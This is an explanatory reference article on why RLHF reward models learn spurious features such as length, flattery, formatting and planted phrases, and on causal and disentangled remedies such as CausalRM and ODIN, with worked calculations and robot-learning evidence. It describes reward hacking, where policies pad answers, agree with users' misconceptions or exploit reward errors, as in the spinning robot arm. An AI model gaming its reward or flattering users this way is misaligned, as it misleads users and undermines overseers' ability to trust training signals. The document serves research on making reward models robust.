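# Causal and Disentangled Representations for Robust Reward Models

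## Reward models and the features they learn by mistake

A reward model is a model, usually a modified language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score that should be higher the more people would prefer the response. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. Nobody writes down for the reward model what a good answer is. It learns from examples of human choices, and in those examples the better answers also tend to have properties that did not make them better: they run longer, say, or use more bullet points. A reward model can pick up those properties and give credit for them. Research on causal and disentangled representations tries to stop this by sorting the information inside the reward model, so that whatever bears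 on quality sits in one place and whatever merely accompanies quality sits in another. (A representation is "disentangled" when separate coordinates or blocks of it carry separate underlying factors.)

### From human comparisons to a score

Reward models belong to a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in three steps. First comes supervised fine-tuning: developers take a language model that can already predict text and train it further on prompts with high-quality answers. Next, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person (sometimes another model) marks one of them as better. Two answers to one prompt, with a verdict, make a preference pair, and the reward model learns from a large collection of such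 pairs. In the last step the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to prompts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards answers that score well. The usual objective for this step is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\,[\,\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the fine-tuned model from the first step. The second term, a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. One reason for charging that price, as Shen, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), is that the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from.

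The reward model has two parts, a backbone and a reward head. The backbone is normally the fine-tuned language model from the first step, which turns the prompt and response into an embedding $h$, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The reward head is typically a single linear layer that multiplies each number in $h$ by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the backbone was originally trained to predict and write text, the embedding encodes many features of a response, including its length, tone and layout as well as whether it is correct, and the head can put weight on any of them.

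Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual verdict. Suppose the model scores the preferred answer at 1.2 and the rejected one at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability is about 0.69 and the loss is about 0.37. If the person had chosen the other answer, the same scores would have given that verdict a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17, and training would have adjusted the scores much more strongly. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss. The loss also does not depend on the reason for the verdict. If one answer is correct and long and the other is wrong and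 short, the model can lower its loss by giving higher scores for correctness, length, or both. Researchers usually evaluate the model by pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher, which does not capture the reasons for the verdicts either.

### What reward models reward besides quality

A causal feature is a property of a response that makes it better by the standard the labels are meant to express. A spurious feature correlates with preferred responses in the training data but does not make a response better. Length is the spurious feature that researchers have studied longest.

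Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran the whole RLHF procedure on WebGPT, a set of human-judged answers to open-ended questions. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. The gain within bins was only 0.02, about 2% of the total gain of 0.82. They then trained a policy without the learned reward model, rewarding it only for approaching a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred that policy to the fine-tuned starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model, though the researchers acknowledge that these judges may have liked length too. The human labels hardly explain the reward model's preference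 for length. Always picking the longer answer matches just 55.7% of the WebGPT verdicts, yet among answers to the same prompt the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. The pattern was weaker on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where a little over half of the gain in score was independent of length.

Those models had 7 billion parameters and came from the early days of open RLHF research, but the problem persists in newer ones. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained standard reward models on newer backbones, using a public set of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, and split the test pairs by whether the preferred answer was the longer one. The model built on Qwen2.5-7B was 80.7% accurate when the longer answer was preferred and 56.9% accurate when it was not. With Gemma2-9B the figures were 80.9%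 and 47.6%, the latter slightly worse than chance. This gap does not show in the overall accuracies of 70% and 66%, partly because the longer answer was preferred in 58% of the test pairs. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models, some of them state of the art, and found that problems with length, agreement with the user and overconfidence persist. They also found a bias towards the style of particular language models and a sensitivity to answer order.

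Sycophancy, or agreement with the user, is harder to measure than length because it can't be counted. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tests for it with prompts in which the user holds a misconception. For each prompt, the study samples 64 answers that agree with the mistake and 64 that correct it, then scores them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers get the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Corrections score higher on most of the rest, but a policy trained on these scores would still learn to confirm many errors.

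A second study, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to rewrite answers so that they exaggerated one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. The model then rewrote each result to remove the exaggeration, so that both answers in a pair would carry any side effects of rewriting. For a question about the benefits of exercise, for example, one answer plainly describes the health benefits, while the other first congratulates the user on asking. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The four reward models in the study chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did. General-purpose chat models acting as judges chose it around 75 to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. The prompts may account for some of the difference between the two studies, since flattering someone who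 asks whether modern art is lazy is different from endorsing a factual error. Across all five features, the reward models' verdicts correlated with the exaggerated feature at +0.36 on average and the human verdicts at −0.12, and the reward models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases.

It can be hard to tell whether a reward model's preference for formatting is spurious. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly chose it too, perhaps because lists help readers. Reward models and people disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. A cleaner test needs pairs in which formatting cannot affect quality, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) builds some. The study adds to an otherwise clean training set a few pairs in which a response in bold type beats the same response without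 it (0.7% of the data), and similar pairs for lists (1.4%). A standard Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the mixture then favours bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, while an indifferent model would choose each about 50% of the time. Formatting bias can also remain after training meant to remove other biases. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) tests a public reward model that other researchers had retrained on data designed to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. The retrained model still favoured bold and lists, and its preference for lists had grown.

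A reward model can also learn to favor a stock phrase. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a training set. At test time they added it to 30% of both kinds of answer, so it no longer predicted which answer was preferred. A standard reward model trained on the altered data averaged 59.2% accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source, 11.4 points below the same design trained on clean data. Yang and colleagues describe this as a test of sycophancy, but the phrase doesn't express agreement with anyone's views, so it seems safer to read the result as evidence about planted phrases.

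*BiasReducer* (2026) also covers hedging, a confident tone and emojis. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which searches for biases without a predefined list, finds redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Some of these features have an obvious surrogate, an observed quantity that can stand in for them, and others do not, which matters for the methods. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and bold type by the number of double asterisks, but there is no similar count for prestigious-sounding language.

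### Why a small error matters

A reward model's slight bias toward longer answers is a more serious problem in RLHF than it would be if the model only graded finished answers. RLHF trains a policy to score highly, and the policy will learn whichever way of doing so is easiest. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises without the improvement the score was supposed to measure.

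In the Anthropic dialogue data, Park and colleagues report, preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 to the score for every token. A gap of four tokens then adds 0.04, which moves the predicted preference from 50% to 51%, too little for anyone inspecting accuracy on such pairs to notice. But a policy can write longer answers than typical pairs contain. If it adds 130 tokens, as the policy in the WebGPT experiment did, the score rises by 1.3, and the predicted preference for the padded answer over an equally good short one rises to 79%. The error per token is the same, but the total error is much larger because the policy's answers are longer.

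Park and colleagues observed something similar with direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy and needs no separate reward model. Their unregularised model, trained on data with that four-token gap, learned to write answers twice as long on average, well outside the range typical of the training data.

### The causal vocabulary and the proposal

Calling a feature "spurious" is already a causal claim, which the methods in this field make explicit with a few terms from the theory of causation. A causal graph shows each quantity as a point, with an arrow from one to another when changing the first would change the second. For reward models, *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses a graph with arrows from content and length to the text of the response, and from the text to the score.

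A confounder is a common cause of two quantities, which makes them rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. Kim and colleagues give the stock example: countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates, because wealth plausibly drives both. In preference data the confounder might be the care that went into an answer, since a careful writer gets more right and also writes more. (Shen and colleagues use the word more loosely, for length itself, because it influences the score and travels with the features that ought to.)

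To tell a real effect from a confounded one, researchers intervene by changing one quantity while holding the others fixed. With a reward model, this means rewriting an answer to be longer or shorter with the same content and scoring it again. Kim and colleagues did this for about 50,000 pairs and counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of the rewrites reversed the model's ranking. They found that 47.4% of the pairs were length-biased. This is not an estimate for preference data in general, because they had kept only pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and because an automatic classifier decided whether a rewrite had kept the meaning. The second limitation applies to length interventions generally, since length is hard to change on its own and shortening an answer often removes something that mattered.

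Such tests check for counterfactual invariance, which means that the score stays the same when only the spurious feature changes. A person can check this for length, at least roughly. Content is harder to check because it is a latent variable, one that nobody observes directly and that can only be inferred from the words. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) treat the whole text as generated by two groups of latent variables, one spurious and one not, and study when a learner can recover the non-spurious group from the data.

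The proposal under examination follows from this way of seeing the problem. A standard reward head reads all of $h$. Yang and colleagues, whose method goes by the name CausalRM, instead have the model compute two shorter vectors from $h$, a causal part $z^{c}$ and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$, and give the head access to the first alone:

$$r(x,y) = g(z^{c})$$

Information about length, flattery and stock phrases should end up in $z^{nc}$. The architecture guarantees that the head ignores this vector, so a policy would then gain nothing by supplying more of these features. But the architecture doesn't control what information each vector contains. The names "causal" and "non-causal" describe the intended separation, which training has to achieve using the same preference pairs from which the standard model learned to reward the wrong features. If $z^{c}$ also encodes length, the head can still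 reward it.

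## How preference training comes to reward spurious features

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that a reward model can learn to favor spurious features such as length even when the labels are careful, and that more data of the same kind doesn't fix the problem. They study a case simple enough to solve on paper, in which the weight on a spurious feature depends only on certain averages over the training distribution. Adding pairs from that distribution makes the estimates of these averages more precise but doesn't change the averages themselves.

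### Two averages that decide the weight

Moya and colleagues assume that each prompt and response has a fixed list of features $\phi(x,y)$, and that training can change only the weights $\theta$ on those features. Some are core features, another name for the causal ones, and the rest are spurious. The policy is log-linear: its probability of writing $y$ is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$. Under direct preference optimisation the loss then becomes ordinary logistic regression on $d$, the features of the winning response minus those of the losing one:

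$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(\beta\,\theta\cdot d)]$$

Here $\theta$ is measured relative to the reference policy's weights. Setting $\beta=1$ and treating $\theta\cdot\phi$ as a score also gives the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model with a linear head on a frozen backbone, so the analysis applies to that design too.

At the start of training $\theta$ is zero and every verdict has a predicted probability of one half. The first gradient step moves the weights in the direction of $\mu=\mathbb{E}[d]$, the average difference between winners and losers. If winners are longer on average, as they are by about four tokens in the Anthropic dialogues, length gains weight immediately. Later steps could still take that weight away again. To find where training settles, Moya and colleagues replace the logistic curve with its tangent at zero, $\sigma(z)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$, and set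 the gradient to zero. The result is a linear equation, $\Sigma\theta=\tfrac{2}{\beta}\mu$, where $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[dd^{\top}]$ holds the average squares and products of the differences. With one core feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the spurious weight is

$$\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s-\Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

The denominator is positive unless the two features are perfectly correlated, so the numerator determines whether length gets any weight. Its first term is the mean bias, which arises when winners and losers differ in length on average ($\mu_s\neq0$). The other term is leakage, which arises when differences in length correlate with differences in quality ($\Sigma_{cs}\neq0$). *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) restates both mechanisms and describes leakage as spurious features inheriting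 the predictive signal of the core ones.

Leakage enters the formula with a minus sign, so when longer answers tend to be better, it pushes the model away from rewarding length. If winners and losers also have the same average length, $\mu_s$ is zero, the numerator is negative, and the model learns to penalise length. In more typical data, winners are both better and longer, so the two terms have opposite effects.

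They cancel, making the numerator zero, when $\mu_s/\mu_c=\Sigma_{cs}/\Sigma_{cc}$, which means that winners are longer by exactly the amount their advantage in quality would predict. Moya and colleagues allow for this, since their theorem claims a non-zero spurious weight only "generically", outside a set of distributions with measure zero. One important exception occurs when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry rule on the core features and the model has those features without error. Logistic regression is then the correct model of the labels, and given unlimited data it puts no weight on length, however strongly length correlates with quality (short of a perfect correlation).

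So length must do more than correlate with quality; it must also help predict the verdict once the model has used everything it can extract about quality. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) state the result more broadly in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a less technical account of the work. They say that preference training gives weight to every feature that correlates with true value in training, even when no label is wrong. This seems too strong as a general claim, but it may be close to true for reward models in practice, because no embedding records without error whether a proof is valid or a medical answer is right.

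### Quality and length in numbers

A small example shows how an imperfect measure of quality lets length in. The figures are this reference's own calculation, not a published result.

Take many pairs of answers to the same prompts. Within each pair, measure the difference in quality and the difference in length, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the two have a correlation of 0.6 and a joint normal distribution. Annotators always choose the better answer. The model has the length exactly, but its measure of quality includes an independent error with variance 0.5. The best linear estimate of the true quality difference, with weight $a$ on measured quality and $b$ on length, solves

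$$1.5\,a+0.6\,b=1,\qquad 0.6\,a+b=0.6$$

which gives $a=0.561$ and $b=0.263$. The coefficients on the left are the variances and covariance of what the model receives (the 1.5 is true quality plus error), and the numbers on the right are the covariances with true quality. Apart from a common factor, these are the weights that the equation of Moya and colleagues gives for the same data. Without the tangent approximation, a Bradley-Terry fit on unlimited normal data reaches the same ratio, and only the ratio affects which answer scores higher.

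The error in measured quality prevents the cancellation because it raises $\Sigma_{cc}$ from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the other averages unchanged. With a common factor taken out, the numerator goes from $1\times0.6-0.6\times1=0$ to $1.5\times0.6-0.6\times1=0.3$.

For normal variables, pairwise accuracy is $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arcsin\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the difference in score and the difference in quality.

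| Score | Correlation of length with quality | $\rho$ | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quality and length | 0.6, as in training | 0.848 | 82.2% |
| Measured quality alone | any | 0.816 | 80.4% |
| Measured quality and length, same weights | −0.6 | 0.668 | 73.3% |

The weight on length is justified in training because length partly corrects errors in the measure of quality, which raises accuracy on held-out pairs by 1.8 percentage points. A developer who compared the scores with and without length on such pairs would pick the one that uses length. If the correlation then reverses, accuracy with the same weights is about 7 points lower than with quality alone. A full reversal is an extreme case, but length starts to reduce accuracy well before the correlation has fallen to zero.

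A method that removes length from the score should therefore lose a little accuracy on data like its training data. The example also suggests that a better measure of quality would help where more pairs would not. Cutting the error variance from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the weight on length from 0.263 to 0.081, while a hundred times more pairs would only make the estimate of 0.263 more precise.

### What more pairs can and cannot change

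Moya and colleagues put this in a general form by comparing a trained model with the best possible weights for the deployment distribution and dividing the shortfall into an estimation term and a shift term. The estimation term comes from having a finite sample. Their bound on it is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of pairs, so four times the data halves the bound, apart from a small remainder due to regularisation. The shift term is the gap between the best weights for deployment and the weights that training would reach with unlimited data, so it doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

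A spurious weight does no harm by itself. If the core averages stay the same, the training objective changes in deployment by about $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\theta_s$ times the change in $\mu_s$. A model that rewards length can therefore look sound while preferred responses keep their usual advantage in length, and perform worse once that advantage shrinks.

The experiments gradually relax the assumptions. In simulated linear data with five core and five spurious features, the learned weights matched the formula, with a second-order correction where the tangent approximation was poor. Moya and colleagues then mixed the features with a fixed random nonlinear function before passing them to a small neural network. When they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, the network ranked about 25% of pairs correctly, far below chance. Thornley and colleagues report that this figure stayed near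 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

In the language-model experiment, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to recommend one of two hotels. Attributes such as price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Details such as building age, lobby size and number of employees did not, but in training they had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true value. After standard training, the model chose correctly in 92.3% of cases when the correlation held, 74.0% when it was absent and 64.2% when it was reversed. Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data, a remedy that also shows that the limit applies only to more data of the same kind.

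The hotel figures show that the mechanism can operate in a language model, but they give little indication of its usual size, because few real preference datasets have a spurious feature that tracks quality as closely as 0.99. The formula is also accurate only over a narrow range. Moya and colleagues put the error of its tangent approximation below 0.02 when the scaled score difference is within 1 of zero, but the error can approach 0.12 at a difference of 2. The formula also assumes fixed features, whereas reward-model training usually updates the backbone along with the head. A backbone could in principle learn to measure quality better during training, which the formula doesn't account for. Moya and colleagues name broader tests on natural preference data as an important next step.

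### When the annotators themselves like length

The annotators in the worked example judged only quality, but real annotators may also prefer the longer of two equally good answers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents this in its causal graph as an arrow directly from the spurious factor to the preference label. In such data, length does cause the label, because lengthening an answer without changing anything else would win it more votes.

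Changing the assumptions in the earlier example shows how much this matters (again, the calculation is this reference's own). Suppose that quality and length are uncorrelated, that the model measures both without error, and that annotators choose the answer with the higher value of quality plus 0.47 times length. The trained model weights length and quality in the ratio 0.47 to 1, almost exactly as before. This score agrees with all of the labels but picks the better answer in only 86.0% of pairs, whereas a score based on quality alone agrees with 86.0% of the labels and picks the better answer every time. In the earlier example, using length improved the model's judgement of quality until the correlation changed. Here it makes that judgement worse from the start, yet accuracy on held-out labels still favours the score that uses length.

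The formula cannot distinguish these situations, because it contains only the averages $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and both situations can produce a positive weight on length. Moya and colleagues are not quite consistent about which one they mean. They assume that people's preferences stay the same when only spurious features change, but their examples of how spurious features arise include annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses when the content is equally good, which violates the assumption. The theorem still holds, because it needs only the averages, but the claim that true preferences give spurious features no weight then cannot be about the annotators' choices.

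For this reason, "causal" has to be defined by the intent behind the labels. If it meant "causes the label", a method that faithfully recovered the causes of the annotators' choices would correctly classify length as causal. Moya and colleagues accordingly call a feature spurious because by design it should not determine the policy's behaviour, even if it can influence annotators. Wang and colleagues promise to separate "true" causal relationships from spurious ones, and add in a footnote that "true" refers to what the user believes is true. Somebody therefore has to decide that length doesn't count, and preference labels alone do not contain that decision. The decision is fairly easy for length, but bulleted lists may help readers, so two developers could reasonably decide differently about them and train different reward models from identical data.

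In comments on the article by Thornley and colleagues, one reader raised the same issue, asking what happens when labels follow whatever looks good to a fallible judge. Thornley and colleagues replied that their method addresses goal misgeneralisation, in which the labels are right but the model learns a correlate of what they express. It does not address reward misspecification, in which the labels reward the wrong thing. They agreed that if the most careful judgement available is still based on appearances, the method cannot take a model beyond it.

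### Earlier evidence from simulated robots

Researchers had seen accurate reward models produce bad behaviour before this theory existed. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, systematically studied the problem with simulated robots, where the true reward is a known formula. They used that formula to label pairs of recorded movements, trained a small neural network on up to 52,326 labelled pairs, and then trained a policy on the network's scores. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward.

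| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success of policy trained on it | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the poor policy above the good one, so reinforcement learning had not merely failed to find the good behaviour. The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the recorded movements, high reward was weakly correlated with high joint speed, and the network had given speed a small positive weight. The policy spun the arm much faster than in any recording, so even that small weight produced a large score.

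Adding more pairs helped some tasks much more than others. When the number of pairs grew from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 5.7% to 60.3%, but success at reaching rose only from 4.0% to 10.0%. In the reaching task, the average true reward also fell from −13.3 to −42.7 while test accuracy improved. On a simpler running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on one speed that the network received directly, the largest dataset produced a reward that ranked the good policy first. The labels were free of noise and the networks had all the relevant inputs, so the failures seem to come more from a lack of coverage than from imperfect measurement, as in the worked example. If no recording shows a fast-spinning arm, the pairs barely constrain the score of one. Performance remained poor in a preliminary attempt that used new recordings from the policy itself, with fresh labels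 in each of 50 rounds, although these should have filled such gaps.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions, first by removing distractor features, which are inputs that do not enter the true reward. In the reaching task, eight of the network's 13 inputs were distractors, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. In the itch-scratching task, removing them cut a measure of how far the policy strayed from the recorded movements (a symmetric KL divergence) from 18.7 to 8.6. In the feeding task, removing them raised the same measure from 4.7 to 7.0. The main problem there was with a causal feature, the distance between the spoon and the patient's mouth. Nearly all the recordings approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute one, and the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the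 head. A reward model that perfectly separated causal from spurious inputs could have made the same mistake.

Label noise also did harm that test accuracy did not reveal. In one condition, a simulated annotator mislabelled just under 3% of pairs by choosing the worse movement, mostly when the two were close in quality. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse, and adding more noisy pairs seemed to make them even worse. For the feeding task, Tien and colleagues compared each learned reward with the true one using EPIC, a distance that depends on which situations are compared. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on the recorded movements (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the movements that policies went on to make (0.164 against 0.130).

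The test of partial observation comes closest to the theory. Tien and colleagues hid from the reward network some of the features that determine success at feeding, including where the food was. Success fell from 97.3% with full information to 4.0%. The task was still feasible, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without access to the hidden features. Without those features, the reward network put more weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, which is relevant to the task, but also on a joint angle and two components of the arm's motion that are irrelevant. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth and spilled the food. As with the noisy measure of quality, the network shifted weight to the features it could still use to predict the label.

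A reward model can fail to learn a feature even when its input contains all the information needed to compute it. In the scratching task, the network received every low-level quantity needed to work out whether a scratch had taken place, yet it still failed after Tien and colleagues enlarged the dataset and the network and removed the distractors. Performance improved sharply only when they supplied a ready-made indicator of a successful scratch. The experiments used small networks, a few robot tasks and synthetic labels, so the percentages do not carry over to language models. But a reward model for language also has to work out from the text whether an answer is correct, while the answer's length is easy to detect.

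## Removing a spurious feature that has been named in advance

Reward models easily pick up on response length, which developers can measure by counting tokens. A developer can therefore add a penalty to the training loss that grows when the scores depend on the token count. Several published methods do this for length and for other features. Each requires someone to name the spurious feature beforehand and supply its value for every training response. The methods differ mainly in which forms of dependence the penalty detects.

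### What it means for a score to ignore length

The definition behind these methods comes from text classification. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, studied how to train a model whose predictions stay the same when irrelevant parts of a text change, and Wang and colleagues carried their definition over to reward models. Let $T$ be a prompt with its response, let $Z$ be a spurious feature such as length, and let $T(z)$ be the text that would have resulted from setting $Z$ to $z$ and leaving all else alone. A reward model $r$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

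$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

For length, the condition compares a 100-token answer with the 50-token answer the same writer would have given to make the same points. It applies to each answer separately, so a reward model can violate it even if it gives long and short answers the same average score.

Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts to work out what an invariant score may depend on. They define the parts by their causal relations to $Z$ and to the label, not by their meaning. The first part, which Wang and colleagues write as $T^{Z,\perp}$, is whatever $Z$ does not influence. The second responds to $Z$ but has no effect on the label, as filler words might. The third responds to $Z$ and affects the label. For instance, a longer answer may have room for a worked example, and the example may be why the annotator prefers the answer.

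A score is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends on $T^{Z,\perp}$ alone. If the worked example is there only because the answer is long, the score must therefore ignore it along with the filler. Some developers would not want that, so Veitch and colleagues let the analyst judge, for each application, whether a dependence is spurious.

### Independence as a substitute for invariance

Ordinary preference data doesn't include the same answer at two lengths, so a developer can't check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead give statistical conditions that every invariant predictor $f$ must satisfy. Which condition applies depends on how the data arose.

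| How the data arose | Example | Condition on an invariant $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| The text influences the label, and a hidden cause influences both the label and $Z$ | Book buyers write more positive reviews and also vote more reviews "helpful" | $f(T)$ is independent of $Z$ |
| The text influences the label, and someone chose the sample by looking at both the label and $Z$ | A developer keeps only pairs in which the preferred answer is clearly longer | $f(T)$ is independent of $Z$ among texts with the same label |
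| The label influences the text | A reviewer decides on a star rating for a film and then writes the review; $Z$ is the film's genre | $f(T)$ is independent of $Z$ among texts with the same label |

In the book-buyer example, the hidden cause affects the votes and the tone of the reviews, but nothing connects it to $T^{Z,\perp}$, so $T^{Z,\perp}$ is independent of tone. Selecting the sample, however, creates a connection between $T^{Z,\perp}$ and the spurious feature. If a dataset includes long answers only when they won, those answers will tend to have better content, even if length and content were unrelated before selection. Comparing only texts with the same label removes this connection if there is no hidden common cause and the association is "purely spurious", which Veitch and colleagues define to mean that $T^{Z,\perp}$ and $Z$ together contain everything in the text that is relevant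 to the label.

The marginal condition (independence overall) and the conditional one (independence within each label) are generally incompatible. Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the wrong one may fail to produce invariance or may discard more information than necessary. Annotators read an answer before they judge it, so in preference data the text influences the label. But preference datasets can also involve both hidden causes and selection, so knowing this direction is not enough to choose between the marginal and the conditional penalty.

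Even the right independence condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because it constrains only the distribution of scores, not how the score of a single answer changes. Suppose a reward model adds half a point to long answers and subtracts half a point from short ones on science questions, and does the reverse in casual chat. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common and otherwise alike, long and short answers have the same distribution of scores, yet changing the length of any one answer changes its score. Independence can also mislead when the causal graph omits a common cause of $Z$ and the text, or when the training data lack some values of $Z$. Such values can arise in RLHF because a policy may write answers longer than any in the training pairs. Veitch and colleagues regard the gap between independence and invariance as a basic restriction of observational data.

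Invariance gives a developer some robustness. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest error in training also has the lowest error in deployment among invariant predictors. This holds if the deployment data follow the same causal graph as the training data, have the same overall frequency of labels, and differ only in the hidden cause or in how the sample was selected. When the text influences the label, the proof also requires the association to be purely spurious. If a hidden cause is involved in that case, its effect on the label must simply add to the effect of the text.

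### When better answers really are longer

The marginal condition assumes that nothing makes length vary together with the rest of the text. Preference data may well break this assumption, for example if careful writers give answers that are both better and longer. A score that measures quality perfectly would then be invariant to length, because shortening an answer without changing its content would not change its score. But the score would not be independent of length, so a penalty on dependence would penalize it anyway.

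The following example, calculated for this reference, has 100 answers, 50 short and 50 long. The correct score is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of good answers | 15 | 35 |
| Number of bad answers | 35 | 15 |
| Average correct score | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Adjusted score of a good answer | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Adjusted score of a bad answer | 0.0 | −0.4 |
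| Average adjusted score | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The correct score has a correlation of 0.4 with length. Subtracting 0.4 from the score of every long answer brings the correlation to zero, and the adjusted score still ranks every good answer above every bad one. But a short answer now always scores higher than an equally good long one. The penalty has biased a neutral score against length, and a policy trained on it would be rewarded for shortening its answers. Making the score fully independent of length does even more damage. If the score can take only two values, at least 20 of the 100 answers must be scored wrongly for long and short answers to have the same share of high scores.

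A conditional penalty does not count against the correct score if every pair contains one good answer and one bad one. All the preferred answers are then good, and the correct score gives each of them 1 whatever its length. But some pairs drawn at random contain two good answers or two bad ones. If annotators pick at random in those cases, 87.5% of the long preferred answers are good, compared with only 56.3% of the short ones. The gap in average correct score between long and short answers is then 0.31 among preferred answers, down from 0.40 among all answers, so the conditional penalty still counts against the correct score.

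A correlation between score and length is weak evidence of bias unless someone also checks the quality of the answers. Under Kim and colleagues' rules for diagnosing length bias, preferring a longer answer is acceptable when its content is better, and counts as length bias when its content is the same or worse. They object that methods which only regularise the reward model never intervene on length, and may suppress differences in style without separating wordiness from content. Zhao and colleagues, whose method drives a correlation towards zero, concede that human preferences may not be independent of length, since people often rate thorough explanations above brief ones and sometimes ask for long answers.

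### ODIN: a second head for length

The simplest remedy leaves the reward model alone and subtracts a fixed amount per token from its score during reinforcement learning. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, found that this helps, but that training the reward model differently helps more. Their reward model has two linear heads on the same embedding. One produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$, and the Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of the two:

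$$\mathcal{L}^R=-\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w)+r^L(x,y_w)-r^Q(x,y_l)-r^L(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. With this loss alone, the model could divide the work between the heads in any way. A further loss assigns length to one of them:

$$\mathcal{L}^L=\big|\rho(r^Q,\text{length})\big|-\rho(r^L,\text{length})$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, computed over the current training batch. The loss is lowest when the length head correlates perfectly with length and the quality head has no linear relation to it. Because the ranking loss adds the two heads' outputs, the length head can account for verdicts that length predicts, so training pushes the quality head less to fit them.

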